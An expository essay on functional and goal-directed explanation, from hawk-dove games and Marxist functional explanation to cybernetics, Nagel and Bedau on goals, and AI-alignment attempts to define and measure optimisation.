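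Now suppose the animals had more dangerous weapons, so that an injury reduced an animal's payoff by 8. The stable share of hawks would fall to a quarter, and every animal's average payoff would be 0.75. All the animals would be better off, even though losing a fight would be worse, because fewer of them would fight.

The hawks are a problem for selected effects too. Fighting hard benefits a hawk when hawks are rare but does it more harm than good when they are common, so it is hard to name *the* benefit that explains the trait. Joshua Christie and colleagues argued in 2022 that such cases are widespread, and that selected effects therefore explain less than philosophers think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two replies. Samir Okasha answers that the problem is less severe if populations usually settle at a stable mixture, as the hawks and doves do. Justin Garson answers that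 we can truthfully cite a recent or partial benefit without giving the full explanation. We can say that hawks exist because they win resources from doves, but we would be wrong to add that the population is better off for having them.

### Whether selection maximises anything

Selection can lower a population's average fitness, that is, its average success in leaving offspring. Many people took a theorem that the geneticist Ronald Fisher proved in 1930 to mean that selection always raises average fitness. On the modern reading, the theorem concerns only the change that selection would produce if everything else stayed the same, including the behaviour of the other animals. The hawks and doves show why this matters. When 10% of the population are hawks, the hawks average 1.7, the doves average 0.9 and the whole population averages 0.98. If hawks replace some of the doves and become 11% of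 the population, the average would rise by 0.008 if the opponents stayed the same. But the new hawks are also opponents for everyone else, so the average actually falls by about 0.004.

Genetics can keep the best type rare even without conflict. People with one copy of the sickle-cell version of a gene have some protection against malaria, while those with two copies have a serious disease. Suppose people with no copies leave 10 per cent fewer children than people with one, and people with two leave none. Selection then keeps the sickle-cell version at about 9 per cent of all copies of the gene. The population's average fitness is then as high as this gene allows, but only about one newborn in six has the best combination, because two parents who each have one sickle-cell copy pass that combination on to only half their children on average.

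Alan Grafen, a biologist at Oxford, has tried to justify talk of maximising in a different way. In his Formal Darwinism project, he proves mathematical links between changes in gene frequency and individuals that act as if choosing the strategy with the highest fitness. In 2016, the philosopher Jonathan Birch examined these results alongside Fisher's theorem and concluded that neither gives biologists a significant general principle of maximisation. A link between an optimum and an absence of selective change, for instance, does not guarantee that a population will reach the optimum. Birch recommends looking for principles that hold under stated conditions, then showing that those conditions were met when a particular trait evolved. For dung flies, this would mean checking that a male's best mating duration does not depend much on how long other males mate.

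In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha allows biologists to describe an organism as an agent with a goal only if its traits evolved for the same overall purpose. Some genes violate this condition. A male house mouse normally passes each of his two copies of a gene to half of his young. But a stretch of DNA called the *t* haplotype interferes with sperm that lack it, so a male with one copy can pass it to about nine in ten of his young. Males with two copies are sterile or die before birth. The *t* haplotype persists because it interferes with sperm that lack it, so this interference is its selected effect. But the effect doesn't benefit the mice, and it can't benefit the DNA, which has no interests.

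## Explaining social institutions by their benefits

People also explain customs, laws and firms by the good they do, although genes do not pass useful customs from parents to children. The Hopi of Arizona, for example, hold ceremonies to bring rain. The ceremonies do not affect the weather, but the American sociologist Robert Merton pointed out that they regularly bring scattered members of the group together, which strengthens their attachment to it. He called this a latent function, meaning a benefit that the participants neither intend nor recognise. This benefit does not by itself explain why the Hopi hold the ceremonies.

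### Hempel and the rain dance

Carl Hempel examined this kind of reasoning in an essay of 1959. For a rain dance, it goes as follows.

1. The group is holding together.
2. It can hold together only if something regularly renews its members' loyalty.
3. A rain dance would renew their loyalty.
4. So the group has a rain dance.

The conclusion does not follow, because a harvest feast or a yearly ball game might work just as well, just as another kind of pump might have done the heart's job. We also can't rely on the first premise to make predictions, because groups do fall apart. We would need evidence that this group tends to restore its members' loyalty whenever that loyalty weakens.

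Hempel still thought that asking about functions could guide research, and *What Functions Explain* (2000) calls this use of functional analysis uncontroversial. Cummins, in *Functional analysis*, criticises the assumption that we name a thing's function in order to explain why it is there. On his view, the function of the dance belongs in an account of how the group works. That account may correctly explain how the dance unites the group, but Merton's readers wanted to use that unity to explain why the dance exists.

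### Cohen's consequence laws

The philosopher G. A. Cohen wanted to keep explanations of the second kind because he thought Karl Marx's theory of history depended on them. Marx held that a society's economy explains its laws. But laws plainly affect the economy too, since a factory owner controls the factory largely because the courts and police will back him. *Analytical Marxism* (Roemer, 1986) collects essays by Cohen and his main critic, the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster. In one of them, Cohen argues that Marx can accept both claims. On his account, the owner's legal rights give him his economic power, and the society has such rights because they sustain such power.

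Suppose that small workshops grew into factories, which produced goods more cheaply. Cohen proposes that the workshops grew because the industry was already one in which growth would bring savings. Neither the savings nor the fact that growth caused them can explain the growth, because the growth had to happen first.

An explanation like this needs a general law behind it, which Cohen calls a consequence law:

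If it is the case that *E* would bring about *F*, then *E* comes about.

Elster shortens this to "If (if *A*, then *B*), then *A*". The inner "if" must be about what *A* would lead to. In elementary logic, "if *A*, then *B*" counts as true whenever *A* is false. On that reading, a society without a religion would automatically satisfy "if it has a religion, it is stable", so the law would imply that it has one. The law would therefore imply that every society has a religion, whatever the effects of religion.

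Cohen agreed that a benefit alone explains nothing. He imagines ten communities without a religion, all close to collapse. A prophet visits all ten, but only one accepts his teaching, because its people like his looks. The other nine perish. The surviving community needed a religion, but that is not why it adopted one. The benefit of religion does help explain why every community left in the region is religious, because those without a religion died out.

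Consequence laws do not remove Hempel's difficulty. A law that every group develops a rain dance whenever one would bind it together is surely false, because many groups that would benefit in this way have never danced for rain. A law that such groups develop *some* binding practice is more likely to be true, but something else, such as living in a dry place, would have to explain why the practice is a rain dance.

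### Elster's feedback loop

In earlier work, Elster had set strict conditions for explaining a practice by its benefit to a group:

1. the benefit is an effect of the practice;
2. it is good for the group;
3. the people who carry on the practice do not intend it;
4. the group does not recognise that the practice produces it;
5. the benefit keeps the practice going, through a causal feedback loop that passes through the group.

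The third and fourth conditions exclude ordinary purposeful acts, such as making tea. If Merton was right, the Hopi ceremonies meet the first four. They would meet the fifth if, for example, people who danced last summer felt closer to their neighbours and so came back this summer. If people come only because they fear a drought, the ceremonies still bind them together, but that does not explain why the ceremonies continue.

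Elster objected that most social examples lack such a loop. Marx wrote that hostility between English and Irish workers kept the English working class weak, and that the ruling classes kept this hostility alive through the press and the pulpit. Elster accepts that employers benefited, but a bystander can benefit from a quarrel he did nothing to start. Elster thinks the English workers' prejudice came mostly from the comfort of having someone to look down on, and that rulers can exploit prejudices but not create them.

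He also complained that Marxists could nearly always find a benefit by choosing how far ahead to look. Cohen had the same worry about claims that everything the state does serves capitalism. Welfare payments and legal protection for trade unions look like exceptions, but a determined theorist can say that they serve capitalism indirectly, without specifying what would count against the claim.

In *The eureka fallacy of optimization*, Holme describes agreeing to mentor a young academic at another university. He denies that he wanted a favour, a better CV or a better reputation. He imagines a theorist replying that Holme was following a norm that had evolved to help people balance their commitments. This reply explains a decision that took seconds by a process that takes years, and many other stories would fit equally well. Holme concludes that anyone who explains something by optimisation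 must show that optimisation is happening.

### Knowing that before knowing how

Cohen replied that we often know that one thing explains another before we know how. A child can know that a match lit because someone struck it, without knowing anything about friction or oxygen. If someone ignorant of genetics sees one insect species after another become resistant to pesticides, they can reasonably conclude that the insects become resistant because resistance protects them. Cohen thinks naturalists before Darwin could have explained animals' useful parts the same way.

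He called the missing account of the mechanism an elaboration and described several possible elaborations for the factories. Managers may have expanded because they foresaw the savings. Or they may have expanded for prestige, and competition may then have ruined the firms that stayed small. Practices can also adapt gradually through use, as Lamarck thought organs did, or people can serve their own interests without fully admitting it to themselves.

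The comparison with naturalists before Darwin is fair, but those naturalists had no way to tell which kinds of benefit matter. A naturalist in 1800 could have been right that animals have eyes because eyes are useful to them, but he would not have expected anything like the *t* haplotype, which persists in house mice without doing them any good.

By 1986 Elster had given up part of his case. His essay in Roemer's collection says that Cohen's proposal is in principle "hard to fault". He had previously thought that only a full feedback loop could strengthen a functional explanation, but he now gives a counterexample. Suppose we know only that talented people rise out of the exploited class whenever their rise would make the regime more prosperous. We can improve this explanation by learning that prosperity creates openings for them and makes the regime more legitimate, even before we learn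 that legitimacy makes people want to rise by their own efforts instead of revolting.

But a consequence law can be true without explaining anything. Elster adapts an example from the historian Paul Veyne, who argued that the subjects of ancient rulers accepted their position because acceptance was easier to live with than resentment. Suppose severe inequality makes people resigned and also makes their resignation useful to the rulers. Then people are resigned whenever resignation would be useful to the rulers, but they are not resigned *because* it is useful. The same could be true of the factories. A large steam engine makes large-scale production cheaper, but it also needs a large building, so workshops might have grown to make room for their engines whether or not growth saved money.

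As with the pendulum and the bomb, we can test this explanation by changing only the benefit. For the ancient subjects, we could look for a society that was just as unequal but where resignation gained the rulers nothing, perhaps because a foreign army had already made revolt hopeless. If the people there were equally resigned, the usefulness of resignation to rulers was not the reason for it. We could also settle the question by finding the feedback loop.

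So Cohen is right that we can have good grounds for a functional explanation without knowing the mechanism, but in the cases that mattered most to him and Elster, Elster is right that historians have to look for it. Cohen wanted to explain capitalism by its tendency to develop society's productive powers. Elster objects that capitalism arose only once, which is too few cases to establish a law. It is also hard to say when capitalism first became the best system for developing them. Cohen suggests that a class able to run production well attracts allies from other classes, but he admits that nobody has yet given a good general account of the mechanism.

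### Firms that behave as if they maximised profit

Economists' models usually assume that firms choose whatever brings the most profit, although managers rarely know enough to work out what that is. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) described a mechanism by which an industry could respond sensibly to its circumstances even if nobody in it did. He imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Before long, the only people still travelling are on that road. If someone moves the petrol stations to another road, the pattern of traffic changes, though no traveller has changed course.

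Similarly, every employer might truthfully say that a rise in wages had not led him to change the size of his workforce. But firms that relied heavily on labour would still have higher costs and fail more often, so the surviving firms would use less labour on average, as the textbook model predicts.

Milton Friedman took the idea further in 1953. In a passage that Evonomics quotes, he says an expert billiard player makes his shots *as if* he knew the formulas for the paths of the balls. We believe this because he could not be an expert without getting much the same results, not because we think he calculates. For a similar reason, Friedman thought that firms behave as if they maximised profit. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) quotes his claim that natural selection "helps to validate the hypothesis".

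Alchian had made a weaker claim than Friedman's, that a firm survives by making some profit. This only requires it to do better than its actual rivals, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone is loafing. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), both evolutionary economists and defenders of maximisation now admire Alchian's paper, but it supports Friedman's conclusion only if some firms already happen to do what is best.

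### When the filter stops working

Suppose an industry has 1,000 firms, of which 100 are large. Each year 5 per cent of the large firms fail and 20 per cent of the small ones. New firms replace them and copy the survivors, so that large and small newcomers appear in the same proportions as large and small survivors. The ratio of large firms to small ones then grows each year by a factor of

0.95 / 0.80 = 1.1875

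Large firms make up half the industry after about 13 years and nine-tenths after about 26. This shift happens without any firm changing its size, and it would happen even if nobody knew that size matters.

The copying is essential. If newcomers choose their size without looking at the survivors, and only a tenth of them choose to be large, the share of large firms never rises above about 31 per cent. At that point, large newcomers only just replace the large firms that fail. Sidney Winter criticised Alchian for neglecting this step. If a firm succeeds without knowing why, other firms may not know what to copy.

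The filter also takes time to work. Suppose that newcomers do copy, but that every ten years conditions reverse and large and small firms swap failure rates. Large firms grow from 10 per cent of the industry to 38 per cent in the first decade, then fall back to 10 per cent in the second. Most firms are therefore small even in the decades that favour large ones, and an economist who assumed in those decades that the most common size was the best would be wrong. A longer stable period gives the better size time to become the more common one, but it also means a longer delay after conditions reverse. After 40 years that favour large firms, 99 per cent of firms are large, and if conditions then reverse, small firms take another 27 years to regain half the industry.

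Elster rejected general appeals to social selection because he thought that social conditions usually change too quickly for institutions to adapt in time. Selection favours only what works now, whereas a planner who foresaw a change could prepare for it.

Even in stable conditions, maximising profit can make a firm less likely to survive. Blume and Easley describe a result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner about firms that maximise the expected value of their dividends. Such a firm pays out any money above a certain level, so its reserves stay limited, and sooner or later a run of losses exhausts them. A firm that keeps more money back pays its owners less but has a better chance of surviving.

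Prices cause another difficulty because they depend on which firms are in the market. As one kind of firm grows, it can change prices in a way that makes another kind more profitable. Blume and Easley showed in 2002 that the market may then never settle down, and that inefficient firms can even drive out efficient ones.

They report similar limits for investors. If people can trade claims on every possible outcome and are equally patient, those with false beliefs eventually lose their wealth to those with true ones. If some of these claims can't be traded, over-optimistic investors may push prices so high that sensible ones spend more now and save less, and the optimists may eventually own everything.

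Some lawyers and economists infer a practice's benefits from its survival. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory* suggests that the bureaucracy and conservatism of profitable firms may help them by limiting the effects of people's biases, and takes the persistence of these apparent defects as strong evidence that they do. But firms can also last through luck. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and if their heirs kept playing, a dozen or so would remain after a thousand. A firm that has lasted a century may therefore have survived without any help from its bureaucracy. To judge how likely that is, we would need to know how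 many firms started out with such bureaucracy and how many of them failed.

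## Goal-directed systems defined by their steady behaviour

Selected effects depend on history, so to find out what a heart or a firm's bureaucracy is for, we have to know how earlier ones fared. But we can see that a dog is heading for its water bowl without knowing anything about its ancestors. The dog goes round a chair in its way and changes direction if someone moves the bowl. Since the 1940s, engineers and philosophers have tried to define aiming at a goal by this kind of steadiness alone, without mentioning minds, ancestors or anything good.

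### Steering by the error

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The project failed, according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of machines that reduce the gap between the present state and a goal.

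Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, propose studying an object by how its output depends on its input, without considering what is inside it. They call active behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed at some final condition, such as a torpedo hitting a ship. Most machines do not behave purposefully in this sense. A clock serves a purpose, but its hands do not move towards a final position. People use guns for a purpose, but they can also fire them at random. In a torpedo that follows its target, by contrast, reaching the target is part of how the machine works.

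Such a torpedo steers by negative feedback, which means that its error determines its next correction, and the correction turns it back toward the ship. Suppose it points 10 degrees to the left of the ship, and each correction turns it back by half the error. It will be 5 degrees off after the first correction, 2.5 after the second, and so on. If each correction were two and a half times the error, the torpedo would swing to 15 degrees on the right, then 22.5 on the left, and miss.

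Rosenblueth and his co-authors noticed the same failure in people with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull. Such a patient has no obvious trouble at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water, his hand swings more and more widely as it nears his mouth, and the water spills. They suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in voluntary movements.

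Rosenblueth and colleagues used "teleological" only for behaviour that feedback guides while it is going on. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological, because it is over before the snake's eyes could correct it. They thought teleology had been discredited chiefly because people defined it as requiring a cause that comes after its effect. A torpedo that steers by the sound of a ship requires no such cause, since the sound reaches it before it turns.

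This definition leaves out aims whose object does not exist. A man who looks in every cupboard for coffee that his wife finished yesterday is aiming at coffee, but no signal from any coffee guides him. It also leaves the choice of goal to the observer, because the error is the distance from whichever final state the observer takes to be the purpose.

### Water in the blood

The American philosopher Ernest Nagel (not the Thomas Nagel who wrote *Mind and Cosmos*) looked for less observer-dependent signs that a system has a goal. He found two, which Bedau and McDonough both describe. A system's behaviour is *plastic* if the system can reach the same state from different starting points or by different routes. It is *persistent* if changes in the system compensate for disturbances that would otherwise keep it from that state, as long as the disturbances are not too great.

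Nagel's main example is a mammal's blood, which stays about 90 per cent water. The kidneys remove water from the blood faster when the animal drinks, and the muscles release more water into it when the animal sweats. Nagel added that, for the system to be goal-directed, the body must be able to bring the blood back to 90 per cent from any amount of water within certain limits. Even if the kidneys have removed the right amount several times, it must also be true that they would have removed more had there been more water in the blood.

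This account handles the search for coffee better. The man would have found the coffee if it had been in any of the cupboards, so his behaviour is plastic even though he fails. The account also requires no signal from the future and no opinion about what is good.

The biologist Daniel McShea has more recently tried to explain how systems come to be plastic and persistent. He proposes that all such systems consist of something that moves inside a larger field that directs it. A torpedo moves through the sound that spreads from a ship, and a cell in an embryo often moves through a chemical that is more concentrated on one side than on the other. The field surrounds the torpedo or cell wherever it starts or strays, and so can always redirect it. McShea concludes that this large surrounding field provides the guidance that seems to come from the future.

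### The equilibrium problem

A marble in a bowl is also plastic, because it ends up at the bottom from any point on the side, and persistent, because it rolls back if someone flicks it. A pendulum in gusts of wind does much the same. Nagel agreed that these have no goals. If they did, he said, nearly every process would have one, and we would learn nothing about a process by calling it goal-directed.

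Broken systems are also a problem for this definition. A faulty thermostat that keeps a room at 35 °C is as plastic and persistent as a good one, so judged by these signs it is working properly towards the goal of 35 °C.

Bedau gives three reasons to reject the view that a system has a goal only if somebody takes an interest in where it ends up. On that view, there would have been no goals before there were people, and organisms that nobody ever discovers would have none. Also, a person can care very much whether a marble reaches the bottom of a bowl without giving the marble a goal.

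Nagel's own solution was to require that the variables be independent, meaning that the laws of nature allow any value of one to occur with any value of another. The variables in the bowl are not independent, because the marble's position fixes the force on it. Near the bottom, a marble 2 centimetres from the centre is pulled back about twice as strongly as it is at 1 centimetre. The amount of water in blood and the rate at which a kidney works are independent in Nagel's sense, because they are connected only by how the body is put together and not by a law of nature.

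Nagel did not make clear which variables had to be independent, and Bedau tries the possibilities in turn. If any two are enough, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band counts as goal-directed, because its length changes with temperature, which is independent of gravity. So does a pendulum hanging from a floating balloon, since the pull of gravity varies with height and the air pressure determines the height. Most real pendulums are a little like these, but unpredictable changes in length do not give a pendulum a goal.

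Requiring at least two independent forces to bring the system back, as the kidneys and muscles do for the blood, would not exclude every system without a goal. Bedau puts a magnet under a pendulum with a steel bob. Gravity and magnetism now both pull the bob to the lowest point, but the pendulum has no more of a goal than before. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated would exclude the pendulum, but it would also exclude the kidneys and muscles, because each responds only to the water in the blood and not to the other.

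Another version requires the disturbances to be independent of whatever corrects them. No working system meets this requirement, because a working system matches its corrections to the disturbances. Nagel therefore made an exception for any match that the system itself brings about. His example was the Watt governor, whose spinning arms swing outwards as a steam engine speeds up, which reduces the supply of steam. When the governor is disconnected from the engine, the engine can run at any speed with the arms at any spread. Bedau answers that the same is true of the marble. If someone smashes the bowl, nothing matches the marble's displacements any more, so an intact bowl also brings the match about.

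Nagel can reply that a disconnected governor still has arms, which can spread to any width whatever the engine's speed. But once the bowl is in pieces, there is no restoring force left to vary. His last version may therefore exclude the marble after all.

Bedau also considers whether a goal requires a complicated connection between disturbance and correction. He imagines a double pendulum in a chamber without gravity, with a balloon, a rubber band and an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall. The temperature in the chamber depends on how many vehicles are on the Golden Gate Bridge. These connections are very indirect, but he still sees no goal. However, the traffic does nothing to bring the bob back, so a fairer test would be a pendulum with a sensor and a motor that pushes the bob towards the bottom whenever it strays. It is less obvious that this machine has no goal.

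### Bedau's marble as an organ of balance

Bedau thinks that equilibrium systems without goals differ from goal-directed systems in lacking a benefit. A woodpecker's hunt for grubs is good for the woodpecker, and the governor is good for the people who use the engine. A marble's return to the bottom of a bowl need not be good for anyone.

To test this, he imagines cases where the marble provides a benefit. In one, an animal gets its sense of balance from an organ like a bowl with a marble in it. (Lobsters have something similar, a small chamber where grains of sand rest on sensitive hairs.) In another, people put a bowl with a marble in it on a surface to see whether the surface is steady. The marble rolls exactly as before, but it now has a function and is part of a system with a goal.

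Bedau uses "good for" a thing to mean in that thing's own interests. A whirlpool in an emptying bath has no interests, so the water that keeps it going is not good for it. On this view, the faulty thermostat has gone wrong because 35 °C is bad for the people in the room.

McDonough objects that this would make claims about goals hard to test. A biologist should be able to find out that a bear is swatting at a beehive to get honey without first deciding whether honey is good for the bear. He allows biologists to speak of an animal's good as long as they can replace the phrase with something measurable, such as calories. Bedau answers that we discover what makes a plant healthy by ordinary investigation, without a theory of justice. Bedau is right about plants in dry soil, but McDonough is right about the bear, since a fat bear with bad teeth may be swatting at the hive to get honey that will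 harm it.

The marble test also has a gap, because Bedau added a feedback loop along with the benefit. An animal with a sense of balance notices when it tilts and corrects itself. He replies that putting a marble and bowl into a larger and more complex system is not enough to create a goal. A solar system with many moons and comets could contain a simple equilibrium system, and neither would have a goal. But a solar system does not correct its tilt either. To separate the benefit from the feedback, we need a system that corrects its errors and gains nothing by it.

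### The heat-seeking missile

McDonough's example is a heat-seeking missile chasing an aircraft. If the missile swerves left, most people would say that it did so in order to hit its target. But it explodes on impact, so it is hard to see how hitting the target could be good for the missile.

Bedau could say that the good belongs to the people who made or fired the missile. McDonough replies that a stolen missile aims just as well for the thieves. A missile that hits a friendly plane also aims just as well, though it defeats the purpose of the people who fired it. He then imagines a storm that blows through a factory full of parts and happens to assemble an identical missile. Nobody built this one for a purpose, but it behaves the same way.

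In a note, Bedau says that a system can be goal-directed without being of value, provided an appropriate person believed or intended that it would be. This covers the stolen missile, which the thieves expect to be useful to them, and the accident, in which the crew meant to hit an enemy. It does not cover the missile from the storm, which nobody designed or intended to use. Bedau could insist that this missile only seems to aim, much as Millikan said that the heart of an accidental double would only seem to have a function.

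A heat-seeking missile aims at something in a sense that requires no benefit. It turns towards whatever is hottest, even if that is a flare that nobody gains by hitting or the aircraft that launched it. A pilot can therefore divert it by releasing flares. What people hope to gain explains why they build and fire missiles, but it doesn't explain why a missile in flight turns left.

### Optimisation in bits

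Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, took up the problem again. They worried about machines that would steer the world strongly towards an outcome nobody wants, so they asked how to tell whether a system is steering towards anything, and how strongly.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposes a way to measure the strength. List all the possible outcomes and rank them by the preferences of the supposed optimiser. Then count those that are at least as good as the one that happened. If there are *N* outcomes and *n* of them are at least as good, the optimisation power in bits is

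log₂(*N* / *n*)

If only one outcome in 1,024 is at least as good as the one achieved, the score is 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The second best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits. Putting seven books in alphabetical order picks out one of 5,040 possible orders, which scores about 12.3 bits.

The measure requires a ranking of outcomes, and we can always invent one to suit what happened. If we toss a coin 30 times, the resulting string is one of about a billion. If a mind had wanted exactly that string, it would have scored 30 bits. Yudkowsky answers that a claim about what a mind wants must shorten our whole description of events. This claim doesn't, because it takes 30 bits just to specify which string the mind wanted.

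We also should not speak of optimisation when a plainer description is available. Yudkowsky says there is no need to say that a coin that always lands heads *wants* to. The same goes for a marble that comes to rest in the lowest of 1,024 equal patches inside a bowl, even though it scores 10 bits if we suppose that it prefers to be low. Talk of optimisation is useful when, after disturbing a system, we can no longer predict its next steps but can still predict where it will end up. He grants that this depends on who is predicting. A sufficiently powerful mind might predict people as we predict machinery and never need to mention what they want.

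*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) restates the measure in terms of how likely each outcome would be by default. The score is the logarithm of one over the default probability of doing at least as well. Finding the right default is hard, as a commenter on the essay points out, since getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. The score also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. Second place out of three scores about 0.58 bits whether it was nearly as good as first or hardly better than last. The essay tries to fix this by weighting outcomes by how good they are above the worst one, but adding a terrible outcome that has no chance of happening can then make the score as low as one likes.

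### Bottle caps and livers

Under other definitions, a system optimises something if there is much more of it than there would be if the system were missing or did something random. Filan (2018), in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, gives two counterexamples. The first, which Filan credits to Abram Demski, is a bottle cap. It keeps in water that would otherwise evaporate, or spill if the bottle fell over, but it is only a rigid object and is not optimising anything. The second is Filan's own liver. If it failed, he could not work and his bank balance would fall, but it would be silly to say that his liver is optimising his bank balance.

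Yudkowsky's rule about plainer descriptions excludes the cap, since "a rigid object of this shape" covers everything it does, but the liver is too complicated for any short description, so the rule does not exclude it.

Comparing what happens with what would happen without a system can also miss a real optimiser. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* (2024), Filan imagines playing the board game Go and choosing each move to improve his chance of winning. Unknown to him, the master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him and will take over if he vanishes or starts to play very badly. Removing Filan would make his side more likely to win, but he is not trying to lose.

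Filan wanted a definition based on a system's internal workings, so that a programmer could examine a piece of code before running it and tell whether it optimises anything. In a later review of his own essay, he wrote that as far as he knew, nobody had yet produced such a definition.

### Finding the square root of two

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, goes back to behaviour, but considers the whole system without separating an optimiser from what it works on. He defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from any of a large set of states, its basin, to a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way.

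His first example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It minimises (*x*² − 2)², which is zero when *x*² is 2. At each step it calculates the slope, 4*x*(*x*² − 2), and subtracts a thousandth of the slope from *x*. If *x* starts at 1, the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004, and the one after that is about 1.008. Near the answer, each step removes about 1.6 per cent of the remaining error, so the error becomes ten times smaller in about 143 steps.

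Suppose someone interrupts the program and changes the estimate to 3. The slope there is 84, so the next estimate is 2.916, and the program gradually returns to 1.41421. It gives the same answer a little later, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone overwrote a number they were using.

The basin is smaller than Flint implies when he says that the first estimate can be any number. With steps of this size, the program finds the positive root from any starting point between 0 and about 15.87. From 16, the first step overshoots to −0.256, and the program ends at the negative root, as it also does from −1. At 0 the slope is zero, so it stops at once with the wrong answer. From 100, the first step takes it to about −3,899, the next to more than 200 million, and the estimates grow until the program fails. This fits Flint's general point that every basin has an edge and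 that a system pushed over it dies.

A system that settles down is an optimising system only if it still reaches the same outcome after being disturbed. If someone moves one billiard ball while the others are rolling, the balls come to rest in different places than they otherwise would have. A satellite pushed into a new orbit stays there. But builders sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a plan will build the planned house even if someone takes down a wall during the night.

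Flint compares such systems in three ways. *Robustness* is how many kinds of disturbance a system can overcome, and how large they can be. A self-driving car can still reach its destination if someone moves it to another street, but not if someone scrambles its software. *Duality* is how far we can separate the part that optimises from the part it changes. A robot is easy to separate from the vase it moves, but a tree has no separate part that makes the rest grow. *Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target while it works as well as before. Changing a few bits of the robot's memory could make it put the vase somewhere else, but giving a tree leaves of another shape would require changing the genes in all its cells.

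Flint does not count a capped bottle of water as an optimising system. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule that gets out does not return. He rejects the question of whether a person's liver is an optimiser. A person trying to earn money forms an optimising system together with the economy, and that system cannot do without the liver. He thinks asking whether the liver is the part that optimises is like asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. Socrates would have called the liver a necessary condition and then named the cause, but Flint declines to name one.

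That is a good answer about livers, but it leaves out much of what Filan wanted. Someone about to run an unfamiliar program needs to know about that particular program, and to apply Flint's definition they would have to run it and disturb it. Flint's definition works better for Go, as Filan says, because the player works towards a win from many positions and against many replies, whoever is standing behind him.

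A review posted below Flint's essay argues that it leaves out learning. An agent can steer towards an outcome in many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Because Flint's definition doesn't require this ability, the reviewer says, it counts bacteria that spread an infection and a climate that warms itself further as optimising, although they need quite different remedies from a dangerous AI system. The reviewer also finds a fixed set of targets too crude, because outcomes can be better or worse by degrees.

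### Does the ball in the valley count?

Flint accepts the case that Bedau and Nagel were trying to exclude, a ball in a valley. He calls it an optimising system, but a weak one. The ball returns to the bottom if someone moves it or changes its speed, but not if someone puts a fence in its way or carves it into a cube. If we add a robot programmed to get the ball to the bottom, the robot will lift it over the fence.

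This answers Nagel's worry that a concept that covers nearly everything is useless. Nearly everything has a temperature, and it is still useful to know how hot things are. Bedau's pendulums also fit this account. A pendulum with a magnet below it would still return to its lowest point without gravity, so it is slightly more robust than an ordinary one. The comparison is rough because there is no agreed way to count the kinds of disturbance.

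In Bedau's sense of "goal", a claim about a system's goal implies something about what is good, because a goal requires a benefit, or at least somebody's belief in one. In Flint's sense, the claim describes only where the system will end up and how hard it would be to stop it. If someone reverses one sign in the robot's code, the robot will move the ball just as persistently towards the highest point of the valley, and the valley, ball and robot will still form an optimising system.

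Flint's sense is more useful to someone who has to deal with a machine. It treats the missile from the storm like any other missile and the faulty thermostat like a good one, which is correct if we want to know what will happen when we open a window. But it doesn't let us identify the thermostat as faulty, because for that we have to know what temperature people want or what would be good for them.

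But Bedau's sense does not give Socrates the explanation he wanted either. In the animal with the organ of balance, the marble rolls to the bottom exactly as it did in the bowl. The organ's usefulness may explain why such animals have it, if their ancestors survived because of it, but it does not affect how the marble rolls.

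## Predicting behaviour by asking what would be best

We can often predict what a system will do by supposing that it has a goal and working out what would serve that goal best. This works on people, mice and chess programs, even if we know little about their inner workings. It is less clear whether such a prediction explains anything, or whether we can infer the system's actual goal from the prediction's success.

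### Three ways to predict a chess program

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the *physical stance*, we would trace the electrical input through every component until the machine printed its reply. Nobody could do this for a whole game, but we can use this stance to predict that an unplugged machine won't answer. From the *design stance*, we would follow the program's instructions and assume that every part works. From the *intentional stance*, we suppose that the machine has goals, such as checkmate and winning pieces, and information about the board, and we expect it to make the most rational move. Even in 1971, the best programs were too complex for their designers to predict from the design stance, so a human opponent had to rely on the intentional stance.

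The intentional stance requires the most assumptions. Someone using the design stance assumes that nothing is broken, and someone using the intentional stance also assumes that the design is good. If a chess program overvalues its queen, an opponent who expects it to make the best move will sometimes predict the wrong one.

A later essay, *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981), sets out the method in steps. We treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then work out what it ought to want. We then predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of those beliefs. A mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another will go for the cheese. If the mouse has not seen the cat, we should predict that it will do what would be best if there were no cat. The prediction therefore depends on what the mouse would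 judge best, as with the man who took an evening walk when sitting in a chair would have been better for him.

### Foreseeing the win without the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the Read the Sequences website, Yudkowsky imagines a chess game between Garry Kasparov and an ordinary grandmaster, Mr G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, and in any position he would guess the same move for both. But because he believes Kasparov is the better player, he predicts that the game will end in one of the vast number of positions in which Kasparov has won.

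Yudkowsky also gives a more familiar example, in which a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident that they will arrive, and he would be equally confident if the friend lived in another district. Astronomers predict a planet's position by working forward from where it is now, but Yudkowsky can predict where the drive will end without knowing where it starts, provided that his friend wants to get to the airport and knows the way.

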